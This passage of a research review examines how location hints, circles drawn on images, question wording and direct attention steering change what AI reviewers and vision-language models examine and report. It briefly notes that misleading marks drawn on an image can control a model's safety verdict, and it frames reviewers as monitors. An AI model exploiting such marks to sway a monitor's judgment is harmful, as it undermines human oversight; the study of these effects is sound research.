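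True notes clearly helped only when the model audited the code before seeing them, much as a radiologist might read an image unaided before seeing the marks. This order raised accuracy by five points, but Liu and Gao did not repeat the test on fresh data.

A fuller experiment would vary the location and the presence of a fault independently. The three explanations then predict different results:

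| Change from a review with no hint | The mark reveals that an error exists | The mark shortens the search | The mark deepens analysis of that place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that there is an error, but not where | As much gain as from a mark | Little gain | Little gain |
| Mark a harmless line in a sound item | More false alarms | No more false alarms | No more false alarms, perhaps fewer |
| Mark a harmless line in a faulty item | Reviewer finds the fault more often | Less often | About as often |
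| Mark the fault in a very short item | Gain | Little gain | Gain |
| Mark one of two faults | Reviewer finds the other fault more often | Less often | About as often, unless the extra effort comes at its expense |

The mark should not describe the suspected problem. The prompt without a mark should still include a note that some items are marked, because just mentioning a hint can change the model's threshold for reporting an error.

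The last row matters most to anyone who relies on hints in practice, but it has the least evidence. No experiment found so far gives an AI reviewer a location hint for one fault and counts how often it misses a second, unmarked fault in the same item. Existing data sets are poorly suited to such an experiment. For example, Tyen and colleagues' annotators stopped at the first mistake, and the pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions that Liu and Gao used have labels for only one flaw.

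Such an experiment would be fairly easy to build by planting two independent faults in each item, so that finding one gives no clue to the other. Half of the marked copies would mark the first fault and half the second, to balance any difference in difficulty. The experiment would also need unmarked copies containing both faults, because a reviewer may stop after finding one fault even without a hint. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% in the share of unmarked faults found would take about 350 items in each condition, a modest number for an AI reviewer, and fewer if the same items appeared in both.

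## Marks and questions that point at part of an image

The experiments with error locations mostly compared verdicts, so they could not show where the model had looked. This is easier to study with images, because each piece of an image that a model processes has a place on a grid, and researchers can map the model's attention back onto that grid. They can also give a direct location hint by drawing a circle around an object. A question can also point to an object by naming it.

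### From picture to tokens and back

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. It usually has three parts. A vision encoder cuts the picture into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Each list can also include information from every other patch. A small network then converts the lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model processes the converted lists, called visual tokens, in one sequence with the text.

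The picture takes up most of that sequence. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 2,305 visual tokens per picture for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with about 65 for the question and standing instructions together.

Visual tokens keep the order of the grid, so a token's position in the sequence gives its row and column. A 512-by-512-pixel image divided into patches 16 pixels across has 32 rows of 32 patches, so the 100th token is the fourth patch in the fourth row. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues, 2025) uses this correspondence to link tokens with objects, treating a token as part of an object if the object covers more than 10% of the token's patch. To draw an attention map, researchers shade each patch according to the attention weight from the answer to that patch's token.

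Such a map is easy to misread. The encoder has already mixed the patches, so a token from one corner may carry information about the rest of the picture. Models also attend heavily to patches that contain nothing relevant, called attention sinks.

A third difficulty is that the answer can use the picture without attending to it directly. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count objects and blocked its attention to the picture at different stages. When the model replied with just a number, blocking attention during the reply did not lower accuracy, as long as the question's tokens had been able to attend to the picture. Those tokens had apparently collected the information the answer needed. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the same block lowered accuracy, unless the text already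 listed the colours needed for the count. So if the answer attends little to a region, that is weak evidence that the model ignored it.

### Circles drawn on the picture

Researchers have used drawn marks to point models at part of an image since at least 2023, when Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi reported that a red circle could direct CLIP, an earlier model that matches pictures with captions, towards whatever was inside the circle.

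*SAVeS* (Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem, 2026) tested how circles drawn on an image affect a model's safety judgments. The model receives a picture and an instruction for a household robot, and should refuse if following the instruction would be dangerous in that scene. Each scene has a safe and a dangerous version with the same instruction. For example, a robot can safely put the items on a counter into a jar if they are sweets, but not if they are detergent pods and the jar is labelled for children. The researchers took 67 pairs from an existing collection, MSSBench, and generated another 60.

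A refusal counts as a hit if the scene is dangerous and as a false alarm if it is safe. GPT-5 also judged whether each refusal named the actual hazard, which shows whether the model refused for the right reason.

In one experiment, the researchers used the model's own attention to decide where to draw red circles. They combined the attention weights from all layers, ignoring the edges of the picture, where attention sinks were common. They then circled either the three regions with the most attention or the three with the least.

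| Model and scenes | Red circles | Dangerous scenes refused | Actual hazard named | Safe scenes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MSSBench | None | 34.3% | 10.4% | 14.9% |
| | On high-attention regions | 53.0% | 10.6% | 25.8% |
| | On low-attention regions | 48.5% | 9.1% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MSSBench | None | 31.3% | 6.0% | 16.4% |
| | On high-attention regions | 32.3% | 7.7% | 16.9% |
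| | On low-attention regions | 23.8% | 3.2% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, new scenes | None | 78.3% | 63.3% | 21.7% |
| | On high-attention regions | 76.7% | 70.0% | 15.0% |
| | On low-attention regions | 81.7% | 73.3% | 15.0% |

With circles on the image, the smaller model refused many more dangerous instructions but named the real hazard no more often. Almost all of its extra refusals cited a wrong hazard or gave no reason, so the circles seem to have changed what it reported without improving detection. The larger model improved on the new scenes, where it named the hazard in a few more cases and refused four fewer safe instructions out of 60. It improved about equally whether the circles marked regions it had attended to or neglected.

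These results are too imprecise to show much about sensitivity. With 60 to 67 scenes of each kind, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.25, and no d′ in the table differs from its baseline by as much as 0.4. The results also provide limited evidence about what the model examined, because Hinojosa and colleagues circled regions without regard to whether they contained the hazard and did not measure attention again afterward. The neglected regions may or may not have gained attention.

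Circling the relevant objects gives clearer results. The next table shows how four commercial models performed on the MSSBench scenes without circles, with circles, and with circles plus an instruction to focus on them.

| Model | Dangerous scenes refused | Actual hazard named | Safe scenes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% → 72% → 75% | 45% → 66% → 70% | 10% → 13% → 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% → 58% → 81% | 27% → 42% → 54% | 24% → 13% → 33% |
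| Gemini 3 Flash | 58% → 76% → 84% | 48% → 72% → 76% | 15% → 9% → 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% → 27% → 61% | 9% → 21% → 10% | 21% → 13% → 49% |

With circles alone, all four models named the actual hazard more often, by 12 to 24 percentage points, and three of the four refused fewer safe instructions. A lower criterion cannot explain this, because it would have increased false alarms. The circles seem to have helped the models recognise what was circled. Gemini's d′ rose from about 1.2 to 2.1.

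Telling Claude to focus on the circles had a different effect. Claude refused far more instructions in both kinds of scene and named the real hazard half as often as with circles alone. Its d′ fell from about 0.5 to 0.3, and its criterion moved from 0.86 to −0.13.

The circle's colour also matters. When Qwen3-VL-8B saw the MSSBench scenes with red circles, it refused 73% of the dangerous instructions and 39% of the safe ones. With white circles in the same places, it refused 42% and 15%. Sensitivity was nearly the same (a d′ of 0.90 with red and 0.83 with white), but the criterion moved from −0.17 to +0.62. Red evidently suggests danger, so a red circle is partly a hint about the verdict. Colour made much less difference on the newer scenes.

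Coordinates written into the prompt can replace a drawn circle, but neither is consistently better. On MSSBench, coordinates raised the same small model's hits and false alarms by 10 points each, while circles raised its hits by 19 points and lowered its false alarms by about 4. Coordinates did better than circles on the newer scenes.

Hinojosa and colleagues also tried deliberately misleading marks, which made the models refuse most instructions whether the scene was safe or dangerous. A person or program that can draw on an image can therefore control a model's verdict without improving its perception of the scene.

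None of these experiments included a second hazard outside the circle, so they cannot show whether a mark makes a model neglect the rest of the picture, as CAD marks made people do in the search experiments.

### Open questions and yes/no questions

A model has to look at the chair to answer either "What colour is the chair?" or "Is the chair red?" In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the form of the question changes where the model attends. They took 10,000 questions about photographs in which annotators had drawn boxes around the relevant objects, and produced an open, a yes/no and a multiple-choice version of each question.

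Because the answer can get visual information through other tokens, they measured attention with a method called rollout, which follows the indirect routes. In simplified form, for layer ℓ:

A(ℓ) = ½ W(ℓ) + ½ I

R(ℓ) = A(ℓ) R(ℓ−1)

W holds the attention weights in that layer, and I, the identity matrix, stands for the information each token carries forward unchanged. R accumulates the routes through all the layers so far. Suppose the answer puts 20% of its attention on a word in the question, and in the layer below, that word puts 30% of its attention on a patch. The calculation halves both weights, so this route adds 10% × 15% = 1.5% to the patch's total. Rollout counts only attention weights and leaves out what the feed-forward steps do with the information.

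In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of attention inside the target box was 19% for open questions, about 12% for yes/no questions and about 13% for multiple choice. The yes/no and multiple-choice versions also drew less attention to the image as a whole, and that attention was more spread out, with a larger share on attention sinks. Attention was similar across all three versions in the early layers but differed in the middle layers, roughly 12 to 22, where the model combines text with visual information. Changing the question affected attention about three times as much as changing the instruction at the end, such as a request to answer yes or no.

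The three versions also produced different answers. Among questions that a model had answered correctly in the open form, three models got at least one of the other two versions wrong more than 15% of the time. This rate would be high even if wording had no effect. If a model answered each version correctly 90% of the time, and its errors on the versions were unrelated, it would get at least one of the other two wrong on 19% of the questions. The rate also does not distinguish a failure to see the object from a bias towards one answer.

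To better test whether attention matters, Fan and colleagues scaled up the attention weights inside the box to the level for open questions and measured accuracy again. It rose by about 1.3 percentage points for both yes/no and multiple-choice questions. On a harder set of about 300 questions about small details, it rose by 2.0 points for yes/no and 2.9 for multiple choice. Raising attention to the whole picture added 0.2 points on the first set and between 1.6 and 2.7 on the harder one.

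Fan and colleagues call the misplaced attention the principal cause of the lost accuracy, but the gains support only the weaker conclusion that it contributed. A gain of one to three points is hard to compare with the loss because the inconsistency rate is on a different scale, and nothing here shows that the gain recovered most of the loss. However, scaling up one set of weights is crude and may not restore everything that the wording had changed, so the gains may understate the role of attention.

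They then tried a gentler method. They trained eight extra tokens, added at the end of the question, to restore the attention pattern of open questions. The average score on four benchmarks rose from 62.5 to 64.0. Training the tokens without the attention target gave 62.6, so most of this small gain came from the target.

So wording can change what a model examines, which has some effect on its answers. If the same holds for reviewing, "Is there a fracture in the wrist?" could make the model examine the wrist less well than "Describe the wrist" would. These experiments used everyday photographs and did not test this.

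More detailed wording does not reliably direct a model either. Sengupta and colleagues asked models to count simple shapes, first with a general request and then with requests that added the objects' texture, colour and shape, none of which changed the right answer. On pictures of textured objects, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the exact count 24% of the time with the general request and 13% with the most detailed one. But details about a textured background helped most of the models. The researchers suggest that a description helps when it makes the objects easier to separate from the background, and hurts when it gives the model more features to process.

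### Why the order of picture and question matters

In most language models, a token's representation cannot depend on later tokens, so a question can affect the representations of the image patches only if it comes before the image. A circle drawn on the image affects them whether the question comes before or after the image, because the circle is part of the image.

Abhinandan and colleagues tested five models on NaturalBench and found that four did better when the question came after the image. This may seem surprising, since someone who knows what to look for can search better. In NaturalBench, a model answers two questions about each of two pictures. The model scores only if all four answers are right, so a bias towards "yes" doesn't help.

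| Groups of four answered correctly | Question, then picture | Picture, then question | Question before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.0% | 35.1% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.2% | 27.7% | 19.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.6% | 35.5% | 36.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0% | 12.3% | 12.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.2% | 22.6% | 25.3% |

When the question came first, LLaVA answered "yes" every time. Gemma did not follow the pattern. It lets each image patch use information from the patches before and after it, but it is also the largest of the five models, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

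The models did represent the picture differently depending on the question, when the question came before it. In one example, the researchers showed Qwen3-VL a living room with football on the television and a sleeping cat, and asked either what sport was on or what the cat was doing. They compared the image patches' representations under the two questions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The similarity was exactly 1 in every layer when the picture came first, but fell to 0.825 by the last layer when the question came first.

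Both questions changed the whole picture in nearly the same way, although the sport question was about the television and the other was about the cat. About 95% of the change was common to the two questions, and the patches that changed most under one also changed most under the other (a correlation of 0.98). Even after the researchers removed the common part, the remaining change was not concentrated on the object each question was about.

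This evidence comes from one picture and two questions, and Abhinandan and colleagues treat it only as suggestive. Qwen3-VL also feeds visual information into the language model at several layers, which could blur an originally local effect.

Another measurement of the same picture did show that the model had recognised the right things in the right places. The logit lens translates a token's internal state into the words the model would most likely produce from it. Patches on the cat gave words such as "asleep" and "striped", and words about cats were 8.6 times as strong inside the cat's outline as outside it. When the question came before the picture, these readings changed with it, but not in a consistent direction, so they do not show that asking about the cat made the model examine the cat more.

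The models seem to have done worse with the question first because they attended less to it when answering. The researchers looked at 150 cases that Qwen3-VL got right with the picture first and wrong with the question first. When the question came first, hundreds of visual tokens separated it from the answer, and the model's attention to it while answering peaked at 7%, compared with 15% when the picture came first. Attention to the picture was higher with the question first, peaking at 24% compared with 9%.

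They chose those cases because the order had changed the answer, so the effect sizes are not typical. A test on 250 question pairs chosen without regard to the outcome supports the explanation. When the picture came first, blocking the answer's attention to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, and blocking its attention to the picture did not lower it. When the question came first, blocking attention to the picture lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, and blocking attention to the question did not lower it. This fits Osaka and colleagues' finding that a question placed after the picture can collect visual information that the answer then uses.

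Comparing the last two columns of the table helps isolate the effect of putting the question before the picture. In both columns the question comes just before the answer, but the last column adds a copy before the picture, where it can influence the patches. Gemma and InternVL3 did slightly better with the extra copy, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA did about the same, and Qwen2.5-VL did much worse. On Winoground, a harder test of matching captions to pictures, Qwen3-VL improved from 32% to 38%. The extra copy therefore changes how these models represent a picture but does not reliably improve their answers. Training may be part of the reason, since developers usually train such models with the picture first.

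### Attention on the right place and a wrong answer

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things by adding or removing a detail. They gave birds a third leg, dogs a fifth and the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, then asked models to count the legs or stripes. Five leading models of the time got every count right on the original pictures but averaged 17% on the altered ones, and 2% on the altered animals. About three quarters of their answers to the altered pictures were the usual answer, such as four legs for a dog. People who saw the altered animals for two seconds were right 94% of the time. GPT-5, the best of the newer general-purpose models tested, reached 31%.

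To check whether the models miscounted because they did not look at the legs or stripes, the researchers mapped the attention of Qwen2.5-VL-7B as it produced the number. When an Audi logo had five rings instead of four, the model attended strongly to all five but answered "4". Maps for altered flags, car logos and three-legged animals showed the same pattern. The researchers give only examples and do not report how often this happened, and attention to a ring does not prove that the model registered it as a separate ring.

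Stronger evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers trained to read one fact from a model's internal states. Vo and colleagues trained probes on a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. A probe on the vision encoder was right 95% of the time, and one on the last layer of the language model 89%. The model's own answers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, because nearly all of them were "four".

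Enough information about the extra leg had therefore reached the last layer, but the model did not use it. However, an image generator had added the fifth leg to an ordinary picture, so the probes may have detected traces of the editing as well as the leg. The researchers also tested plain drawings of four or five rectangles, which had no such traces. On these, the probes were right at least 98% of the time and the model 66%. This supports the finding that the model encodes information it does not use in its answers. It also suggests that habit does not fully explain the errors, since there is no usual number of rectangles in a row.

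In Shaikh and colleagues' classification of human misses, these would be decision errors, where the person looks at the target but doesn't report it. A location hint should help little with such errors, and the available evidence is consistent with that. When Vo and colleagues told the five models to find each leg and count them one by one, accuracy on the altered animals rose from 2.1% to 2.8%. In another task, they asked the models about the one cell that broke the pattern in a grid of dots or tally marks. The models were right 22% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers were the number that would have fit the surrounding pattern.

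Models specially trained to point at objects did much better. Molmo-72B, which can list the coordinates of each thing it counts, was right on 49% of the altered animals overall and on 90% when it did so. Pointing was optional, so the model may have pointed more often on easier pictures. But the gap is large, which suggests that having to mark each leg, unlike being told to look, makes a model use what it has seen.

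## Changing a model's attention and internal states directly

Circling part of a picture or rewording a question can change a model's attention, but it also gives the model new information, so a changed answer can have several causes. Researchers who run a model on their own computers can avoid this problem by keeping the text and picture the same and changing the attention weights, or other internal numbers, while the model runs.

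### Reweighting four tokens

For one position in one attention head, the attention formula becomes three lines, in which q is the position's query and kⱼ, vⱼ, sⱼ and aⱼ are the key, value, score and weight of token j:

sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √dₖ

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(s)

output = Σ aⱼ vⱼ

Suppose a user highlights the fourth of four tokens, which has an attention weight of 0.1. The simplest way to steer attention toward it is to multiply the other three weights by 0.01 and then divide all four by their new total, 0.109, so that they add up to one again.

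| Token | Value | Original weight | After scaling | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.004 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| 4 (highlighted) | 5 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.917 |

The output rises from 1.4 to about 4.7. The other tokens keep their proportions to each other, but their combined share falls from 90% to 8%. Adding 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, to the fourth token's score before the softmax has the same effect.

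The size of the change depends on the starting weight. If the fourth token had started at 0.1%, the same scaling would have raised it only to about 9%. A token's contribution also depends on its weight and value together, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) points out. If the fourth token's value were 1, like the others, the output would be 1 regardless of the weights.

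### Highlighting part of a prompt

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, the first method to use this kind of scaling to highlight part of a prompt. PASTA changes only some of the model's attention heads. To choose them, the researchers steered one head at a time on 1,000 training examples from each of four tasks and kept the heads that ranked high on every task. This left between 25 and 86 heads for LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta.

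In one task, they highlighted an instruction to write in the JSON data format, and in another, an instruction to replace "he" and "she" with "they". In the third, the model had to name a person's occupation from a biography, and they highlighted the first sentence, which mentions it. In the fourth, the prompt contained an old fact and a new one that replaced it, and they highlighted the new one.

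| LLaMA-7B | No highlighting | Asterisks around the text | PASTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 60.0% | 18.6% | 96.6% |
| Pronouns changed | 71.8% | 39.1% | 96.4% |
| Correct occupation | 87.4% | 90.6% | 95.3% |
| New fact preferred to old | 58.5% | 57.7% | 99.6% |

Written emphasis helped on only one task and made results much worse on two. The PASTA figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers had used examples of each task to choose the attention heads. When they chose heads without examples from the task they were testing, the average over all their measures fell from 95% to 86%, still well above the 67% without highlighting.

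Steering can also make a model neglect what the user did not highlight. With the JSON instruction highlighted, GPT-J, an older model, produced valid JSON 91.5% of the time, up from 28.8%, but gave the correct occupation only 18.6% of the time, down from 25.1%. Steering a different set of attention heads raised the occupation figure to 79.4%, so the loss was avoidable. In LLaMA-7B, steering every head made JSON performance worse than no steering. Zhang and colleagues suggest that steering every head amplifies the highlighted text at the expense of other information the model needs.

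PASTA is expensive because it needs the full table of attention weights. For a prompt of 4,362 tokens, that is about 19 million numbers per head, and modern software such as FlashAttention saves time and memory by never storing the table. In March 2026, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, presented SEKA, which edits the keys of the highlighted tokens before the model computes any weights. In simplified form:

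k′ = k + gPk

The matrix P keeps only the part of the key that lies along certain directions, and g sets the strength of the edit. To find the directions, the researchers paired passages with questions that did or did not make a phrase relevant, and compared the phrase's keys. They used singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a matrix. They edited only the heads whose keys differed most between the two kinds of question.

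Suppose a key is (2, 1), P keeps only the first number, and g is 0.5. The edited key is then (3, 1). The match between query and key rises from 3 to 4 for a query of (1, 1), but falls from −1 to −2 for a query of (−1, 1). The edit's effect therefore depends on the query, whereas PASTA multiplies the highlighted token's weight relative to the others by the same factor for every query.

On prompts averaging 4,362 tokens, SEKA raised the time per prompt from 0.55 to 0.58 seconds, while PASTA raised it to 1.58. With ten prompts at once, PASTA increased peak memory from 28 to 51 gigabytes and SEKA left it almost unchanged. SEKA was also usually more accurate, as the results for Qwen3-8B show:

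| Qwen3-8B | No highlighting | Asterisks | PASTA | SEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact preferred to old | 39.0% | 56.2% | 92.7% | 99.1% |
| Correct occupation | 76.1% | 80.6% | 86.3% | 88.7% |
| Pronoun score | 98.0 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 98.6 |

Asterisks helped this newer model, though much less than steering did on the first two tasks. With random directions in the same heads instead of the learned ones, Qwen3-8B still preferred the new fact 96% of the time, but Gemma3-12B did so only 63% of the time, down from 99%. Keys determine only how much a token contributes. *PRISM-Δ* (2026) also edits the values, which reduced the damage steering does to fluency.

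In each of these benchmarks, the highlight marks text that the model should obey or believe, and the highlight is always right. None of them involves finding faults. Another of Li and colleagues' tests is closer to the problem of unmarked faults. The model had to answer a question from 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. Models tend to miss answers in the middle of such a list, and highlighting the middle passages with SEKA made them much better at finding those answers. Accuracy for answers near the start or end of the list could fall, depending on how many heads the researchers steered, but it fell little with 41 to 48 heads in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. PASTA generally did worse than no steering on this test.

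*Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) applies attention steering to code. The researchers used programs deliberately made hard to read, for example by renaming variables and adding useless statements. These changes lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at predicting what a program does from 76% to 64% on one benchmark. Their system, CodeSteer, recovered much of the lost accuracy by using conventional program analysis to find the statements that can affect the output and steering the model's attention towards them. The steered models also wrote longer reasoning, which may explain some of the gain. The main tests were on predicting what a program prints or which statements run, but the researchers also applied the method to detecting buffer overflows, a common security flaw.

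### The dispute over attention as evidence

In the four-token example, very different weights can produce the same output if the values are alike, so a map of attention may be poor evidence of what a model relied on. Jain and Wallace tested this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), mainly on recurrent networks, an earlier design that processes text word by word. Their networks then applied a single attention step before answering.

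One network classified a film review as negative and put most of its attention on the word "waste". The researchers found another set of weights that concentrated on "was" and gave the same score. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. In other tasks too, they could often find very different weights that left the answer almost unchanged. The attention weights also correlated only weakly with a direct measure of how sensitive the answer was to each word (a rank correlation of about 0.37 for film reviews).

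One exception was identifying diabetes from hospital records. For patients who had diabetes, changing the attention weights changed the network's answer, probably because a few telltale words provided most of the evidence. Jain and Wallace suspect that attention maps mislead because the network has mixed information from neighbouring words into each word's representation. In a simpler network without this mixing, the correlation for film reviews rose to about 0.65.

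Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that an experimenter cannot swap a network's attention weights at will, because the network computes them with parts it learned together with everything else. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text and had not shown that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

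They first gave every word equal weight. This barely lowered accuracy on two news-sorting tasks, so attention could not have explained much there. They then trained networks to imitate the original answers while attending differently. This worked, although the new weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simpler network that handled each word separately. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitating networks' weights. The original weights had apparently captured something about which words mattered. In one of the four tasks, however, the imitating networks' weights worked just as well.

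Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the alternatives they found should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account of a network's decision. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends dropping attention for this purpose and using methods designed to measure how much each input word affects the output. An attention map is therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about what a model used, but not proof.

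### Testing parts of a model by changing them

Jain and Wallace intervened on the only attention step in a small network. A transformer has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, and later researchers have mostly tested which of them matter for a particular task. In activation patching, a common method, the experimenter runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies one component's internal values from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second answer changes to match the first.

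*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) used an approximation of this method on a simple reviewing task. Four small language models judged whether solutions to sums were valid, and half of the solutions contained an error such as 5 + 8 = 16. A few attention heads in the lower and middle layers largely controlled the verdict. These heads compare the numbers written in the solution and do not check the sum, so they would have little to detect if a solution repeated the same wrong number throughout.

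The models worked out the correct sum mostly in later layers, after this check. When the researchers added internal states from later layers back into earlier ones, the models became much better at detecting errors. If larger reviewers have a similar weakness, pointing them at the faulty line might not help, because the check would still happen too early.

### Choosing which part of a picture a model describes

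The clearest evidence that attention can control what a model reports comes from work with images. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips with six panels in a row and asked what was happening in each panel in turn. For each of the model's 1,152 attention heads, they measured how much attention went to the panel in the question. They call the 100 highest-scoring heads gaze heads, most of which are in layers 20–28. When the model describes a whole strip, the gaze heads' attention moves from panel to panel along with the text.

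To test whether these heads control the description, the researchers asked about the main event in the strip without naming a panel, and forced all of the heads' attention within the picture onto one panel. They did this for each panel of 500 new strips. Another model, Claude Sonnet, then judged which panel the answer matched best.

| Heads redirected | Answer matched the chosen panel |
|---|---|
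| 100 gaze heads | 83.1% |
| 100 heads with unusually strong attention to the picture | 69.0% |
| 100 random other heads in layers 20–35 | 14.6% |
| All 1,152 heads | 0.9% |

Guessing would give 16.7%. Redirecting every head produced nonsense, much as steering every head had harmed LLaMA-7B. The comparison with random heads depends partly on which heads are sampled. When the researchers sampled from the half of all heads with the lowest gaze scores, the match rate was 38.6%, still far below that of the gaze heads. Rewording the question lowered the main result to between 65% and 83%.

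The researchers also moved the gaze heads to a new panel every 50 tokens while the model was writing. The model then described the panels in roughly the order they had chosen (a rank correlation of 0.87). In the example they give, however, it still numbered its descriptions 1, 2, 3 as if it were going through the strip from left to right, so the numbers did not match the panels it described.

The method also works on ordinary photographs. When the researchers directed the gaze heads to an object and asked what was in "this part of the image", the model named that object 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when they redirected other heads. The rate fell to 61.7% for small objects, which matters because many faults in images are small. Models from several other families responded similarly, with match rates of 60–70% on the comic strips. Two LLaVA models reached only 35–39%, and a model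 called Bunny reached 8%. Gandikota and Bau suggest that these three may have scored lower because their developers did not train the vision encoder together with the language model.

Attending to a region is only one step in producing an answer about it. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) used interventions to find heads with different functions in a related task. Gandikota and Bau's top 100 heads included 23 of the 32 that took in the next item from the picture, but only four of the 16 that passed the information on and none of the 16 that determined the language of the answer. A reviewer could therefore attend to the right place and still fail at a later step that its attention to the picture does not reveal.

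### When an encoded position reaches the answer

In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, Wang and Xu (2026) studied a later step. They asked ten vision-language models which quarter of a picture contained a named object, with four lettered options. Earlier work had found that a model's internal state at the object's name encodes the object's position. Wang and Xu tested when this information affects the answer.

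The researchers averaged the internal states for objects in each quarter, then subtracted one average from another, for example top left minus bottom right, to get a direction that represents a change of position. If the model uses this information, adding five times the difference to the state at the object's name should shift the answer towards top left. They measured how often the answer changed to the intended quarter and subtracted the rate for a random vector of the same size.

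When the prompt asked for only a letter, the push changed more answers than a random push did in all ten models, by 8 to 33 per 100 at each model's best layer. The position was already detectable in the earliest layers, but pushing there had almost no effect, so a model can contain information well before the layers where it can influence the answer.

The wording of the prompt changed the result. The next table gives the effect for five of the models, measured at the layer where the third prompt worked best.

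| Extra answers changed, per 100 | "Answer with only the letter" | "Let's think step by step" | Describe where the object is, then give only the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.9 | 8.1 | 13.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 15.8 | 0 | 10.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 23.6 | 0 | 16.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 8.1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 6.9 | 0 | 40.3 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed nearly all of the effect in eight of the ten models, but asking the model to describe the object's position preserved it. Janus's large increase is partly due to the choice of layer, since the letter-only prompt reached 32.5 at a different layer.

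Wang and Xu conclude that abstract reasoning in words suppresses the route from position to answer, while visual description preserves it. A simpler explanation may be how each prompt asked the model to reply. Wang and Xu measured the effect on the first token of the reply, and a model about to reason step by step does not normally begin with a letter. Both visual prompts, like the first prompt, asked for only a letter at the end, which may have kept the effect visible.

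Their own checks show that the information is not lost. In three models, they measured again after the reasoning, just before the model gave its letter, and the push again made the intended letter more likely. They also had the models write full answers while pushing them towards wrong quarters. With the letter-only prompt, accuracy fell by 8 to 21 percentage points in nine of the ten models. With step-by-step reasoning, it still fell by 13 to 16 points in three models that had shown almost no immediate effect. The prompt therefore seems to change when and how the position affects the answer more than whether it does.

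The effect also depends on the size of the push, which was five times the natural difference between two positions. At the natural size, the push changed at most about five more answers per 100 than a random push did. Janus showed the largest effect on the next token, but the push did not lower the accuracy of its full answers, so a large immediate effect does not guarantee a change in what the model finally writes.

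### What an intervention can prove

The instruction "look at line 212" also implies that someone suspects a problem. The model may reject the code because of that hint alone, so a changed verdict doesn't show whether it also processed line 212 differently. An experimenter can avoid giving the hint by shifting attention to line 212 in selected heads and leaving the prompt unchanged. If this changes the verdict and the same shift in other heads does not, that would show that attention to line 212 in the selected heads can alter the outcome.

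Even if moving a reviewer's attention directly changed what it examined, that would not show that a written hint works in the same way. Gandikota and Bau provide part of the evidence that it does. The gaze heads shift to the panel that a written question asks about, and moving them without a written cue changes the description. The model also followed written instructions perfectly when asked for the panels in each of the 720 possible orders. The remaining test would be to give the written hint while preventing these heads from shifting. If the hint stopped working, that would show it depends on them.

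An intervention on a reviewer would also need the usual controls of steering attention to harmless lines and counting the faults the reviewer finds elsewhere. None of these studies does this with a reviewer. A very strong intervention such as Gandikota and Bau's prevents the chosen heads from attending to the rest of the picture, so it cannot show how much a model would neglect after a milder, written hint.

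Developers who use a commercial model over the internet cannot run such tests on it. They send text or images and receive a reply, while the attention scores, keys and internal states exist only on the provider's computers. PASTA does not need to read or alter the model's weights, but it must change attention scores during the computation. Developers therefore have to run the model themselves, which requires a copy of the weights, or rely on the provider to offer highlighting as a feature. They could instead experiment on a model with public weights, but results can transfer poorly between models, as the gap between 83% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 8% for Bunny shows. Without the weights, developers fully control only the input, including how much of the work the reviewer receives.

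## Giving the reviewer only the flagged part

The strongest way to point a reviewer at a passage is to give it only that passage. A highlight may not change what the reviewer reads, but the reviewer cannot examine text it never receives. Another model usually chooses the passage first, and that choice limits what the reviewer can find.

### Monitors and long transcripts

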